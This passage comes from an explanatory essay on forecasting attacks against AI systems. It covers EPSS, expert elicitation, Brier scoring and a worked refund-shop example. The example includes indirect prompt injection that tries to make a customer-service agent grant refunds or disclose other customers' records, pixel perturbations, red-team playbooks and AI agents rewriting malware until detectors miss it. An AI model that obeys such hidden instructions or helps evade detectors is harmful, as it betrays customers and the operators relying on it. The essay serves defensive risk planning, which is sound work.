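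In *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization*, Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues (2023) explain how they built the third version. They began with 6.4 million records of attempted exploitation from July 2016 to December 2022, collected by four organisations that run intrusion detectors and decoy computers around the world. Each record gives a date and a CVE number, and together the records cover 12,243 flaws, or 6.4% of all those published. They then trained a machine-learning model to predict such records from 1,477 facts about each flaw, such as its age, its maker, and whether anyone had published code that exploits it. The first version had predicted exploitation within a year, but users found 30 days more practical because it fits many companies' patching cycles.

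#### How well does EPSS work?

The current version of EPSS, the fifth, was released on 15 June 2026. *EPSS V5 Is Here* reports that version 5 scored 0.633 on data from 4 May 2026, while version 4 scored 0.514. The score is higher when a model ranks exploited flaws above the rest. A random guess would score about 0.025 and a perfect model 1. These results come from Empirical Security, which develops EPSS and sells support for it.

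A common rule is to fix every flaw with a severity of 7 or more out of 10 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). According to Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4*, a company that followed this rule would have to fix 50.7% of all flaws, including 74.6% of those that attackers exploited in the next 30 days. With version 4 of EPSS, it could fix about the same share of the exploited flaws by fixing 6% of all flaws.

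Independent results are more mixed. Martinuz and Ceravolo (2026), in *Ties at the Top*, tested version 4 of EPSS on flaws published between mid-March and December 2025, assuming a company could examine only 5% of them, chosen 30 days after publication. Within the next 180 days, 40 of the flaws appeared on the US government's list of known exploited vulnerabilities. EPSS had put 16 of the 40 in its top 5% and CVSS had put 5 there, while a random choice would have caught about two. For flaws from the first three months of 2026, EPSS caught 3 of 11 and CVSS caught 4, but so many flaws had the same CVSS score that CVSS could have caught anywhere from 1 to 5, depending on how ties were broken.

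The test was harder than the developer's in one respect, because Martinuz and Ceravolo left out flaws already on the government's list. Predicting that attackers will start using a flaw is probably harder than predicting that they will continue. They also tested whether a flaw would be added to a list within 180 days, which isn't exactly what EPSS predicts. Still, 21 of the 40 flaws in the 2025 group were in neither top 5%, even though there were millions of past attacks to learn from.

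EPSS estimates only how likely a vulnerability is to be exploited. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) notes that the score doesn't account for a company's own defences or how much damage an attack would do, and that FIRST doesn't publish the underlying data, model or code.

#### Why is there no EPSS for attacks on AI?

A model like EPSS needs many past cases, each labeled by whether an attack happened. CVE numbers make this possible for software flaws. A flaw in a popular program is the same on many computers, so detectors in Brazil and Japan can report attacks on it under one number. But a misleading photograph of a lamp that fools one shop's AI agent has no such number, and the same trick may not work on another shop's agent.

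Detection is harder too. Most of the sensors behind EPSS recognise an attack by its signature, a known pattern in the data. A reused photograph contains nothing unusual and is an attack only because the customer is lying about it. Someone has to investigate the claim before labelling it. Individual companies hold the records of these investigations and have little reason to publish them.

EPSS also learns from the flaws that nobody exploited, which are the great majority. Collections of AI incidents, by contrast, contain mostly attacks that somebody noticed and wrote up. The 57 case studies in ATLAS show what has happened, but a forecaster can't calculate an attack rate from them without a list of comparable systems that nobody attacked.

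The shop can partly make up for this by labelling its own claims. If two employees examine 200 randomly chosen claims a month and record what they find, the shop will have 1,200 labelled claims after six months. That is enough to estimate how common reused photographs are, but probably not to learn anything about an attack that occurs once in 10,000 claims.

#### Asking experts

When data is scarce, the forecaster can ask several experts for probabilities. In structured expert judgement, the experts first write down their estimates separately, so that nobody follows the most senior person. They then compare reasons and revise their estimates in private, and the organiser combines the results. In some versions, the experts also answer questions whose answers the organiser already knows, and the organiser gives more weight to those who do well.

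This method produces a number for almost anything, along with a written reason that others can check later. It can't create knowledge that nobody on the panel has. A panel of machine-learning researchers may overrate pixel changes, which they have read a lot about, and underrate bank disputes. The shop should include on the panel someone who has investigated refund fraud and someone who answered customers before the agent did.

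### Stating the forecast

A forecast needs wording that will let the shop decide afterwards whether the event happened. "Photo fraud is likely" doesn't pass. The shop settles on three events that its staff might confirm by 30 June 2027:

- at least ten claims with a doctored or reused photograph, including pictures from an image generator: 70%
- at least one claim that contains hidden instructions to the agent: 40%
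- at least one photograph with optimised pixel changes: 10%

The 70% comes from the shop's records. Staff confirmed ten or more such claims in three of the last four half-years, a rate of 75%. Four periods is a small sample, so the forecaster applies a standard correction, adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, and gets 4/6, or 67%. The agent may attract more fraud, but fewer employees now look at photographs, so less of it may be caught. The panel can't tell which effect is larger, so it rounds to 70%.

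The shop has never seen hidden instructions in a claim, but people put them in web pages, academic papers and CVs, and a customer could add them in a minute. The five panel members give estimates of 20%, 30%, 40%, 55% and 60%, and the shop takes the middle value, 40%. For pixel changes, the panel members rely on the lack of any confirmed case from ordinary fraudsters and on the number of orders an attacker would need.

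The words "staff might confirm" matter because, if nobody at the shop can recognise an optimised pixel change, the third event will appear not to have happened whatever customers do. The shop therefore has to decide in advance how to look for such changes. It might slightly blur a sample of approved photographs and run them through the agent again, since blurring can undo many optimised changes. A photograph whose verdict changes would go to a specialist.

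#### Ranking by loss

The photographs rank first by likelihood, but the data thief from the first step could do far more damage than any dishonest customer. The panel gives a 2% chance that someone will use instructions in a claim to make the agent disclose other customers' records. This forecast counts only successful attacks because idle attempts may be common and harmless. The expected loss from each event is its probability times the average loss if it happens.

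| Event | Probability | Average loss if it happens | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of customers' records | 2% | $1,000,000 | $20,000 |
| Doctored or reused photographs | 70% | $20,000 | $14,000 |
| Hidden instructions to get a refund | 40% | $15,000 | $6,000 |
| Optimised pixel changes | 10% | $5,000 | $500 |

The least likely event now ranks first. It would stay there as long as the average loss was above $700,000, because 2% of that is $14,000, the figure for photographs. Pixel changes still rank last because they lead to the same $100 refund as a borrowed picture, and fewer people would use them.

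### Testing and spending

Suppose the shop has 100 hours of testing time before January, and its testers specialise in image models. Their first plan follows their interests, but the ranking leads to a different one.

| What to test | First plan | Plan after the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Optimised pixel changes | 60 hours | 5 hours |
| Hidden instructions to get a refund | 30 hours | 25 hours |
| Doctored or reused photographs | 10 hours | 40 hours |
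| Disclosure of customers' records | None | 20 hours |
| Routes round the agent | None | 10 hours |

Testers need no special knowledge for the 40 hours on photographs. They can collect pictures of broken lamps from the web, generate others, and submit them from test accounts. To test hidden instructions, they can borrow from existing work. Cunningham and Dotter describe playbooks, or scripted procedures, for imitating attacks on AI systems. The first playbooks involve prompt injection against an organisation's chatbot. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* recommends combining such techniques with the ordinary steps of a break-in. For the shop, testers might start with a stolen customer password and then see what the agent reveals.

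Testing measures how often an attack works, not how often people will try it. Suppose the agent approves 30 of 50 reused photographs and obeys 2 of 100 hidden instructions. The first result would raise the estimated average loss from reused photographs and perhaps their estimated probability, since a trick that works 60% of the time is likely to spread. The second would lower the estimated loss from hidden instructions but hardly change the estimated chance that at least one customer tries them.

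The shop also uses this ranking to budget, comparing what each defence costs over the six months with the expected loss it would prevent.

| Defence | Cost | Expected loss prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Let the agent see only the current customer's order | $3,000 | $18,000 |
| Compare photographs with earlier claims and the web | $4,000 | $7,000 |
| Send claims that address the agent to an employee | $2,000 | $3,000 |
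| Train the model to resist pixel changes | $10,000 | $400 |

With $9,000, the shop can pay for the first three. It would lose money on the fourth even if it had the funds.

The 2% chance of disclosure is the least certain number in the forecast. Forecasters often can't tell 2% from 0.5%, so the shop should check whether the lower number would change its decision. At 0.5%, the expected loss would fall to $5,000, and disclosure would drop from first place to third. Restricting the agent's access would still be worth the money, because it would prevent about $4,500 of loss for $3,000. That changes only if the chance is below about 0.33%.

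### Scoring the forecast

On 30 June the shop checks what happened. Staff have confirmed 14 claims with doctored or reused photographs and two with hidden instructions. They have found no optimised pixel changes.

The Brier score measures how far the probabilities were from the outcomes. Glenn Brier, a meteorologist, proposed it in 1950 for weather forecasts. In its common form for yes-or-no events, it is

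$$B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(f_i - o_i)^2$$

where $N$ is the number of forecasts, $f_i$ is the probability given to event $i$, and $o_i$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who is always certain and always wrong scores 1. For the shop's first three forecasts,

$$B = \frac{(0.7-1)^2 + (0.4-1)^2 + (0.1-0)^2}{3} = \frac{0.09 + 0.36 + 0.01}{3} \approx 0.15$$

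Someone who said 50% each time would have scored 0.25 whatever happened. A forecaster who relied only on the shop's history would have said 75% for photographs and 0% for the other two, because the shop had never seen either, and would have scored about 0.35, almost entirely because of the hidden instructions.

Squaring the errors gives forecasters a reason to say what they believe. Suppose the true chance of hidden instructions is 40%. Someone who forecasts $f$ will score, on average,

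$$0.4(1-f)^2 + 0.6f^2 = (f-0.4)^2 + 0.24$$

which is lowest when $f$ is 0.4. Rounding down to 0% because the event "probably won't happen" would raise the average score from 0.24 to 0.40.

Three forecasts are too few to tell whether the shop's panel is any good. If those two customers hadn't hidden their instructions, the same probabilities would have scored 0.09 instead of 0.15. A panel whose probabilities were exactly right would average 0.18 on these three events, so 0.15 is about what a good panel would get, but a poor one could have got it by luck. The shop will learn more by making many forecasts each half-year and grouping them by probability. If the panel is good, roughly four in ten of the events it gave about 40% should have happened.

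Easy forecasts also make the panel look better than it is. If the shop includes the 2% forecast for disclosure, which didn't happen either, the average score improves to 0.12, although the panel is no better at judging refund fraud. The score also doesn't measure severity, so missing a disclosure of a million records would count no more than missing a pixel change. The shop should therefore compare forecasters only on the same set of events and keep a separate record of what each event cost.

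The two claims with hidden instructions are a reason to raise the 40% forecast for the next half-year. They also show who used the method and what those people asked for, which the shop can use to repeat the first step. If both claims came from honest customers whom the agent had already refused, the shop should start by reviewing its refusals. It should also record any successful fraud that wasn't on the tree, because the Brier score covers only the events it forecast.

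## When has this way of forecasting been right, and when does it mislead?

The refund shop can score its forecasts because each has a probability and an end date. Researchers who wrote between 2018 and 2023 about attacks on AI systems rarely gave either, so nobody can calculate Brier scores for their forecasts. But several made claims specific enough to compare with what attackers have done since.

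### What earlier forecasters expected

In 2018, Gilmer and colleagues expected attackers to preserve whatever makes an input useful to them, but not to bother keeping their changes small. They applied this idea to scenarios that other researchers had used to justify work on tiny perturbations. In one, a driver alters a number plate so subtly that only a traffic camera misreads it. But people can review the photographs, and anyone ticketed by mistake can challenge the ticket. Gilmer and colleagues thought a driver would prefer a spray that overexposes the picture, a retractable cover or fake mud, because those also stop a human reviewer from reading the plate.

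Later evidence mostly supports Gilmer and colleagues. Phishers in July 2022 blurred logos and changed backgrounds, and the people who spread the Christchurch video made obvious edits to it. But Gilmer and colleagues based many of their scenarios on spam, piracy and malware, which were already common, so a forecaster who expected attackers to carry on as before would have done about as well. Their riskiest claim was that they could find no real system whose attackers needed to make changes indistinguishable from the original. The following year, Tramèr and colleagues offered ad blockers as an example. This weakens the claim but doesn't refute it, because Gilmer and colleagues had allowed for such a case.

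#### Five attractive targets

The Belfer Center report of 2019 named five areas as most exposed: content filters, the military, law enforcement, commercial systems that take over human tasks, and civil society. It was right about content filters, which people now try to evade every day, but less accurate about who would lead these attempts. It predicted that future organisations like ISIS would be the first to use "AI attacks" on better filters. The best-documented attempts since then have come from sellers, gambling promoters and video creators, some of whom have broken no rule.

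Even that verdict depends on what counts as an AI attack, and the forecast can't be scored without settling on one meaning. The report defines an attack as deliberately manipulating an AI system to make it malfunction. Cropping a banned video to get it past a filter fits that definition, and extremists' supporters have certainly done that. But the report stresses changes that people can't see, and there is no well-documented case of extremists using those against a filter.

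The report did better on civil society. It pointed out that people under a repressive government might attack face recognition to protect themselves, so an attacker isn't always a criminal. TikTok users who disguise the word "lesbian" are a milder example. Outsiders can't check the military forecast, since armed forces have little reason to announce that someone fooled their systems.

#### A workshop that ranked crimes

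In February 2019, University College London organised a two-day workshop on future crime for 31 people from universities, companies, police forces and government. Caldwell and colleagues (2020) describe the results in *AI-enabled future crime*. Working in small groups, the participants rated 18 crimes that AI might make possible or easier within 15 years. They judged how much each would harm victims ($h$), how much it would profit the criminal ($p$), how achievable it was ($a$) and how difficult it would be to defeat ($d$). The organisers then calculated

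$$\text{severity} = \min(a+d,\; h+p)$$

with each rating adjusted so that 0 was average. Taking the smaller sum means that a crime ranks high only if it is both feasible and serious. For example, a crime with $a+d=2$ and $h+p=-1$ scores −1, however easy it is.

| Crime | Rating | What has happened since |
|---|---|---|
| Audio and video impersonation | High (ranked first) | Fraudsters have used deepfakes, including against face checks |
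| Tailored phishing | High | Scammers have used ChatGPT to translate messages and invent personas |
| Driverless vehicles as weapons | High | Too early to score, since the forecast runs to 2034 |
| Tricking face recognition | Medium | ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts in half a year |
| Exploiting bias, such as manipulating recommendations | Low | Companies have planted prompts that tell AI assistants to trust them |

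The participants seem to have underrated attacks on face recognition. They scored these attacks below average for harm and profit because they expected small crimes. But *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* describes fraudsters who stole photographs, turned them into deepfakes and passed a Chinese tax office's face check. They used the stolen identities to send invoices and obtained $77 million. Small crimes can also add up, and a score for the typical crime may not reflect their total harm or profit.

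The workshop's top choice looks like a good forecast, but the deepfakes in the tax fraud deceived a machine, while the participants had mostly imagined criminals deceiving people, such as a parent who gets a video call from a fake child. The formula also left out how many people would want to commit each crime. The organisers treated $a+d$ as the likelihood that a crime *could* succeed, so the ranking is partly a list of possible attacks with a measure of severity added.

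#### Hidden instructions, predicted in 2023

Greshake and colleagues described indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023). They warned that language-model applications were beginning to read outside text and operate other software, which would let attackers affect users remotely. They demonstrated such attacks on Bing Chat and on applications built for the purpose.

They were right about the mechanism, as the Bankr theft showed. But they had set out to classify vulnerabilities and show that attacks could work, which doesn't predict how often people will try each attack. Most of the hidden instructions researchers have found on the web serve pranks, promotion or protection from scrapers. A reader who took the demonstrations as a forecast of who would use the technique would probably have expected more thieves and fewer website owners trying to keep scrapers out.

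#### The thief who was supposed to build a model instead

Reasoning from motives can also go wrong. Raff, Benaroch and Farris circulated the argument of their paper describing the tax fraud in a June 2023 preprint and published the final version in 2025. They argued that model theft was unrealistic because a thief could more easily build a model, and a copy would never be better than the original. Their example was a translation service with more than 100 languages. Researchers had copied its performance for one pair of languages, but a thief who wanted every pair would have to repeat the work over 5,000 times.

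Anthropic's accusations against three Chinese developers suggest that some companies do think copying is worthwhile, and even much smaller campaigns than it describes would show this. A general-purpose model offers many abilities through one service, so the thief doesn't have to start again for each one. Raff and colleagues were right to ask what the thief would gain, but they assumed that the thief wanted to take the lead, and a company that is far behind may be happy to end up only slightly behind.

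Their own case studies included a 2011 dispute in which Google presented evidence that Microsoft's Bing was copying its search results by tracking what people searched for in their browsers. Microsoft denied copying them in the way Google described. A forecaster who started from what rivals were already accused of doing might have taken the copying of AI answers more seriously.

### Successful attacks may go unseen

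The Belfer Center report warned that attacks on content filters would set off no alarms, because the content would pass through. If so, the known attacks may be mostly ones that failed, and attackers may look cruder than they are. The evidence that attackers use simple methods also comes from fewer studies than it seems to. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) and *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* both rely on Apruzzese and colleagues for the claim that real attackers don't compute gradients.

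Companies can look for unseen successes by checking a random sample of the inputs their model accepted. Raff and colleagues recommend this because it puts a ceiling on how common attacks can be. Suppose a platform examines $n$ approved ads and finds no violations. If a share $u$ of all approved ads were violations, the chance of finding none would be $(1-u)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives

$$u \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

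as the highest share that is reasonably compatible with the result. With 3,000 clean ads, the ceiling is 0.1%. A platform that approves a million ads a year could still be missing 1,000 bad ones, but not 100,000.

The calculation assumes that the person checking recognises every violation. If they recognise only half, the ceiling doubles to 0.2%, and if they recognise none, there is no ceiling. A moderator can recognise a violation without knowing how the ad got past the model. If the medicine seller has altered a picture's pixels, the moderator can still see that the ad is selling medicine. Malware is harder to check because someone has to work out what the program does.

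The attacker's goal also affects how long a successful attack can stay hidden. The medicine seller's ad has to reach customers, any of whom might report it, and fraud leaves money missing from an account. But a spy who copies a file may leave no trace, and the Belfer Center report predicts that military attackers will save a method for an important moment to keep the enemy from discovering it. The lack of known optimised attacks is therefore fairly good evidence that ordinary advertisers aren't using them, but very poor evidence about intelligence agencies.

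### Do new systems create new goals?

In 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from its conversations on Twitter. Users taught it to produce racist tweets. People also enjoyed fooling Not Hotdog, a phone app that decides whether a photograph shows a hot dog. Gilmer and colleagues searched Twitter and found examples, including a dachshund in a hot-dog costume. Presumably hardly any of these people had attacked image classifiers before, and they had no money to gain.

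A forecaster who listed only known offenders would have missed the pranksters who targeted Tay. The forecaster could reply that people have always played pranks, so the goal was old, but no goal will ever count as new if goals are described as broadly as "amusement" or "status". A fairer test is whether the forecaster could have said, before launch, who would attack and why. Tay passes, since a public chatbot that repeats what strangers teach it is an obvious target for pranksters. The website owners who try to sabotage AI scrapers also pass, because some of them had been asking automated visitors to stay away for years.

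Forecasters can reduce the problem by starting with the system as well as past offenders. For each thing the system can do, they can ask who would enjoy it, profit from it or resent it, including people who have never attacked anything. This would probably have added job applicants and academics to a list of likely prompt injectors. It may not help with uses the developers haven't foreseen.

#### Have attackers changed their objectives?

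In *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, Smith and Ingram (2025), of the US government's Sandia National Laboratories, write that attackers are moving away from conventional goals, such as gaining higher access rights and moving through a network. They say attackers now aim to manipulate what AI systems produce, for example by slowing a system down, flooding it with false alarms or making it less accurate.

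However, few people break into a computer just to gain administrator rights. Most want those rights so they can steal data, demand money or cause damage. So the conventional goals on this list are means to other ends, as are most of the new ones. A burglar might set off an alarm repeatedly until the guards ignore it, then break in. Someone who makes an AI security camera raise false alarm after false alarm may have the same plan.

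The real incidents that Smith and Ingram cite support the same conclusion. In early 2024, researchers found more than 100 malicious models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The files used a weakness in a common storage format to run an attacker's code when someone opened them. In late 2022, someone uploaded a harmful package with the same name as a component of PyTorch, a popular tool for building AI models. An installation program could fetch the harmful version instead of the real one, which then collected usernames, system settings and files from the victim's home folder. Neither attack required changing what a model produced. AI developers were a new group of victims, but running code and stealing data are ordinary cybercrime.

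Smith and Ingram don't measure a shift in objectives, and their detailed descriptions of output manipulation are mostly about what attackers "can" or "may" do. But their practical advice is sound even without such a shift. A security team that looks only for stolen files could miss an intruder who alters a model's parameters without stealing anything. The team needs to know about this new method to detect it, even if the intruder's goal is an old one.

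### What happens when attacks get cheaper?

The Belfer Center report predicted that people without technical skills would attack AI systems because others would build tools for them. It said that turning existing attack software into a one-click program would take a weekend. It compared this with deepfakes, which rely on complicated algorithms. Once someone had put the method into an app, amateurs with home computers used it to make fake pornographic videos of celebrities.

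Easy tools have spread since then, though most known examples are of other kinds. Phishers buy kits, and marketers use free tools to create links with hidden prompts for AI assistants. Deepfakes may have caught on because amateurs had no other easy way to make a realistic fake video, but someone who wants to get a picture past a filter can just crop it. A new tool has to beat the methods people already use, so a low price alone isn't enough.

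But those older methods may stop working. Raff and colleagues accept that if a company improves only its ordinary security and its model's accuracy, attacks designed to confuse the model will eventually become the easiest route. They advise companies to include robustness in their long-term plans, even though most have no immediate need for it.

An attacker who has a suitable model for calculating gradients might do nearly as well with a modest computer as with a large budget. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, researchers used a gradient to find promising changes to a file, then tested many versions. Testing more versions at each step helped, but only up to a point.

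A simple calculation shows why a forecast that an attack is "too expensive" needs an expiry date. Suppose an attack costs $F$ to set up and would earn $G$ more per year than a simpler method. If the set-up cost halves every $T$ years, the attack will start to pay for itself within a year after

$$t = T \log_2\!\left(\frac{F}{G}\right)$$

In an invented example, an attack costs $16,000 and earns an extra $1,000 a year. It is a bad investment now, but if the cost halves every year, it becomes worthwhile after four years. If the true cost is twice the forecaster's estimate, the forecast is off by only one year. Nobody knows whether real costs will fall this steadily, and a better defence could raise them again.

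There are signs that set-up costs are falling. The Russian spies that Anthropic described in September 2026 had AI agents rebuild their malware until no security product flagged it, and Alibaba's researchers had a language model rewrite banned posts after each rejection. The first case was a spy operation and the second an experiment, so neither shows that ordinary sellers have automated evasion. But in both, AI replaced skilled labour, which used to be much of the set-up cost. Lower set-up costs don't change attackers' goals, but they may make a ranking of attackers' methods out of date within months.

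### A forecast can change what it predicts

If the refund shop announces that it will look closely at photographs, dishonest customers may try something else. A private forecast can also change their behavior, because the shop acts on it. If the shop blocks so many reused pictures that customers give up before staff have confirmed ten cases, its 70% forecast will look worse even though it helped the shop prevent fraud.

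The shop can reduce this problem by making a separate forecast for each decision it might make, such as a 70% chance with the current checks and 30% with stricter ones. It can score only the forecast for the decision it makes. It should also count failed attempts, because a new defence reduces successes at once, but fraudsters have to fail a few times before they learn that the method no longer works.

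Defences also push attackers to other methods. Suppose 100 customers a year obtain false refunds of $100 with reused photographs, and a new check stops 80 of them. If half of those 80 then dispute the payment with their bank and 60% of the disputes succeed, 24 customers still get their money back. The check saves the shop $5,600, before any fees the bank charges, but a shop that measured only photograph fraud would count a saving of $8,000.

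Publicizing an ordinary software flaw is risky because attackers may not know about it, but the maker can usually fix it. The Belfer Center report notes that the reverse is true of attacks on AI, where the weakness is well known but the remedy isn't. Forecasters who say publicly that people can evade content filters therefore give attackers very little help, but publishing the exact rule a filter uses to catch them would help much more.

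Open discussion can also keep defenders from repeating old mistakes. Researchers got malware past Cylance's detector by adding text that the product treated as a sign of a safe file. Raff and colleagues point out that they had rediscovered the good-word attack on spam filters. Researchers had described that attack in 2005 and had since proposed several defences. A developer who had asked how people beat older filters could have prepared for it.

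### The attacker who comes once

A history of small frauds is almost useless for predicting an attack by a foreign government that might attack once in twenty years. The shop's correction for small samples, which adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, doesn't solve this. After ten years without an attack, it gives 1/12, or about 8% a year, whether the true chance is 5% or 0.05%.

A forecaster can ask how likely an attack would have to be for a defence to pay for itself, rather than how likely the attack is. If a defence costs $200,000 a year and would prevent a $1 billion loss, it pays for itself whenever the annual chance of the attack is above 0.02%. Experts who can't agree on the probability may still agree that it is higher than that. If they don't, they at least know that they disagree about which side of the threshold it falls on.

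Goals still help predict what this kind of attacker will do. A government wants particular secrets, people or military advantages, and it will often have an easier way to get them than confusing a model. Raff and colleagues discuss an attacker who wants to change a patient's cancer diagnosis. Altering a scan so that an AI system misreads it would be much harder than changing the patient's record. A rich attacker can afford the harder method but has no reason to use it unless it achieves something the easier one doesn't, such as staying hidden.

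Military equipment may be an exception. The Belfer Center report predicts that armies will lose drones and weapons in battle, and an enemy who captures one can take the time to study the model inside. Armies may also train many systems on the same expensive data, and anyone who steals that data could use it to design attacks on all of those systems. Winning a battle is an old goal, but in these conditions it justifies white-box methods that would make no sense for the medicine seller.

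### Should developers prepare for likely attacks or the worst ones?

Raff and colleagues argue that most applications of machine learning have no immediate need for adversarially robust models, which are hard to fool deliberately. Such a model can take 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computing to train as an ordinary one, and it is usually less accurate on inputs no one has tampered with. Their argument depends on how common and how harmful attacks are.

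They compare an ordinary model that falls for every attack with a robust one that makes mistakes on attacks only as often as on honest inputs. Let $A$ be the ordinary model's accuracy, $p$ the share of inputs that are attacks, and $r$ the cost of falling for an attack divided by the cost of an ordinary error. Rearranging their equation gives the largest loss of accuracy that a company should accept for robustness:

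$$z^* = \frac{r\,p\,A}{1-p+r\,p}$$

The table shows the result for an ordinary model that is 95% accurate.

| Share of inputs that are attacks | Cost of an attack relative to an ordinary error | Largest acceptable loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | Equal | 0.95 percentage points |
| 0.01% | Equal | 0.0095 points |
| 0.01% | 100 times | 0.94 points |
| 0.01% | 10,000 times | 47.5 points |

The first row is the paper's own example, in which a robust model has to be at least 94.05% accurate to be worth having. The other rows give very different answers. If one input in 10,000 is an attack and it costs no more than any other mistake, almost no loss of accuracy is acceptable. If it costs 10,000 times as much, the company should accept a much less accurate model. The formula ignores the cost of training, so it understates the cost of robustness.

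Raff and colleagues recognise that these costs may differ widely. When a bank's model approves a loan by mistake, the borrower may return the money or a court may recover it, but a fraudster may already have moved it to a country that won't help get it back. Raff and colleagues also list organisations that should take robustness seriously now: governments and their suppliers, businesses such as banks where a successful attack is worth a lot to the attacker, and companies whose models many others build into their products.

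#### The case for assuming the worst

Security designers who follow the tradition of designing for the worst case doubt the estimate of $p$, because past attackers didn't face the new system and future ones will adapt to it. Once somebody finds a successful method, others can copy it, so a rate of zero can become a high one within days. These designers therefore assume that the attacker knows how the defence works and will find its weakest point. The Belfer Center report similarly argues that planning for security before deployment is easier than adding it after an attack.

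But a designer has to decide what counts as "worst". A model that resists every pixel change of a certain size may fail when someone adds a border to the image. Gilmer and colleagues conclude that, unless we are certain of attackers' limits and abilities, making a model more robust has no clear relationship to security.

Worst-case thinking works better when developers apply it to the whole system. They can assume that the model will sometimes be wrong, for any reason, and limit what a wrong answer can do. The two sides largely agree on this. Raff and colleagues argue that the Chinese tax office should have registered people in person and given each of them a cryptographic key, so that fooling the camera wouldn't be enough. The Belfer Center proposes that organisations consider the consequences of an attack before they adopt an AI system, and in some cases decide not to use AI.

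How much to spend on such limits depends mainly on what happens after an attack succeeds.

| Fact about the system | Preparing for likely attacks may be enough | Designing for the worst case makes more sense |
|---|---|---|
| Stakes | A success costs a small, capped amount | A success could kill someone or expose many people's records |
| Reversibility | The operator can remove the post or recover the money | Nobody can undo the harm |
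| Speed of repair | The operator can change the system within hours or days | The model is inside equipment that will stay in use for years |
| Number of copies | The method works on one system | Many organisations use the same model |

Operators can often stop a particular attack on an AI system even if, as the Belfer Center report holds, nobody can patch the underlying flaws. A platform, for example, can add the hash of a re-edited video to its blocklist within minutes. Fast repair doesn't help the first victims, so it matters most when each successful attack does little harm.

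One system may need both approaches. Each false refund claim costs the shop little, and the shop can change how it checks photographs every month, so it can reasonably focus on the tricks customers are likely to use. But the shop can't take back a customer's address once a stranger has it, which is a reason to restrict the agent's access to orders even if nobody has tried to misuse that access yet.
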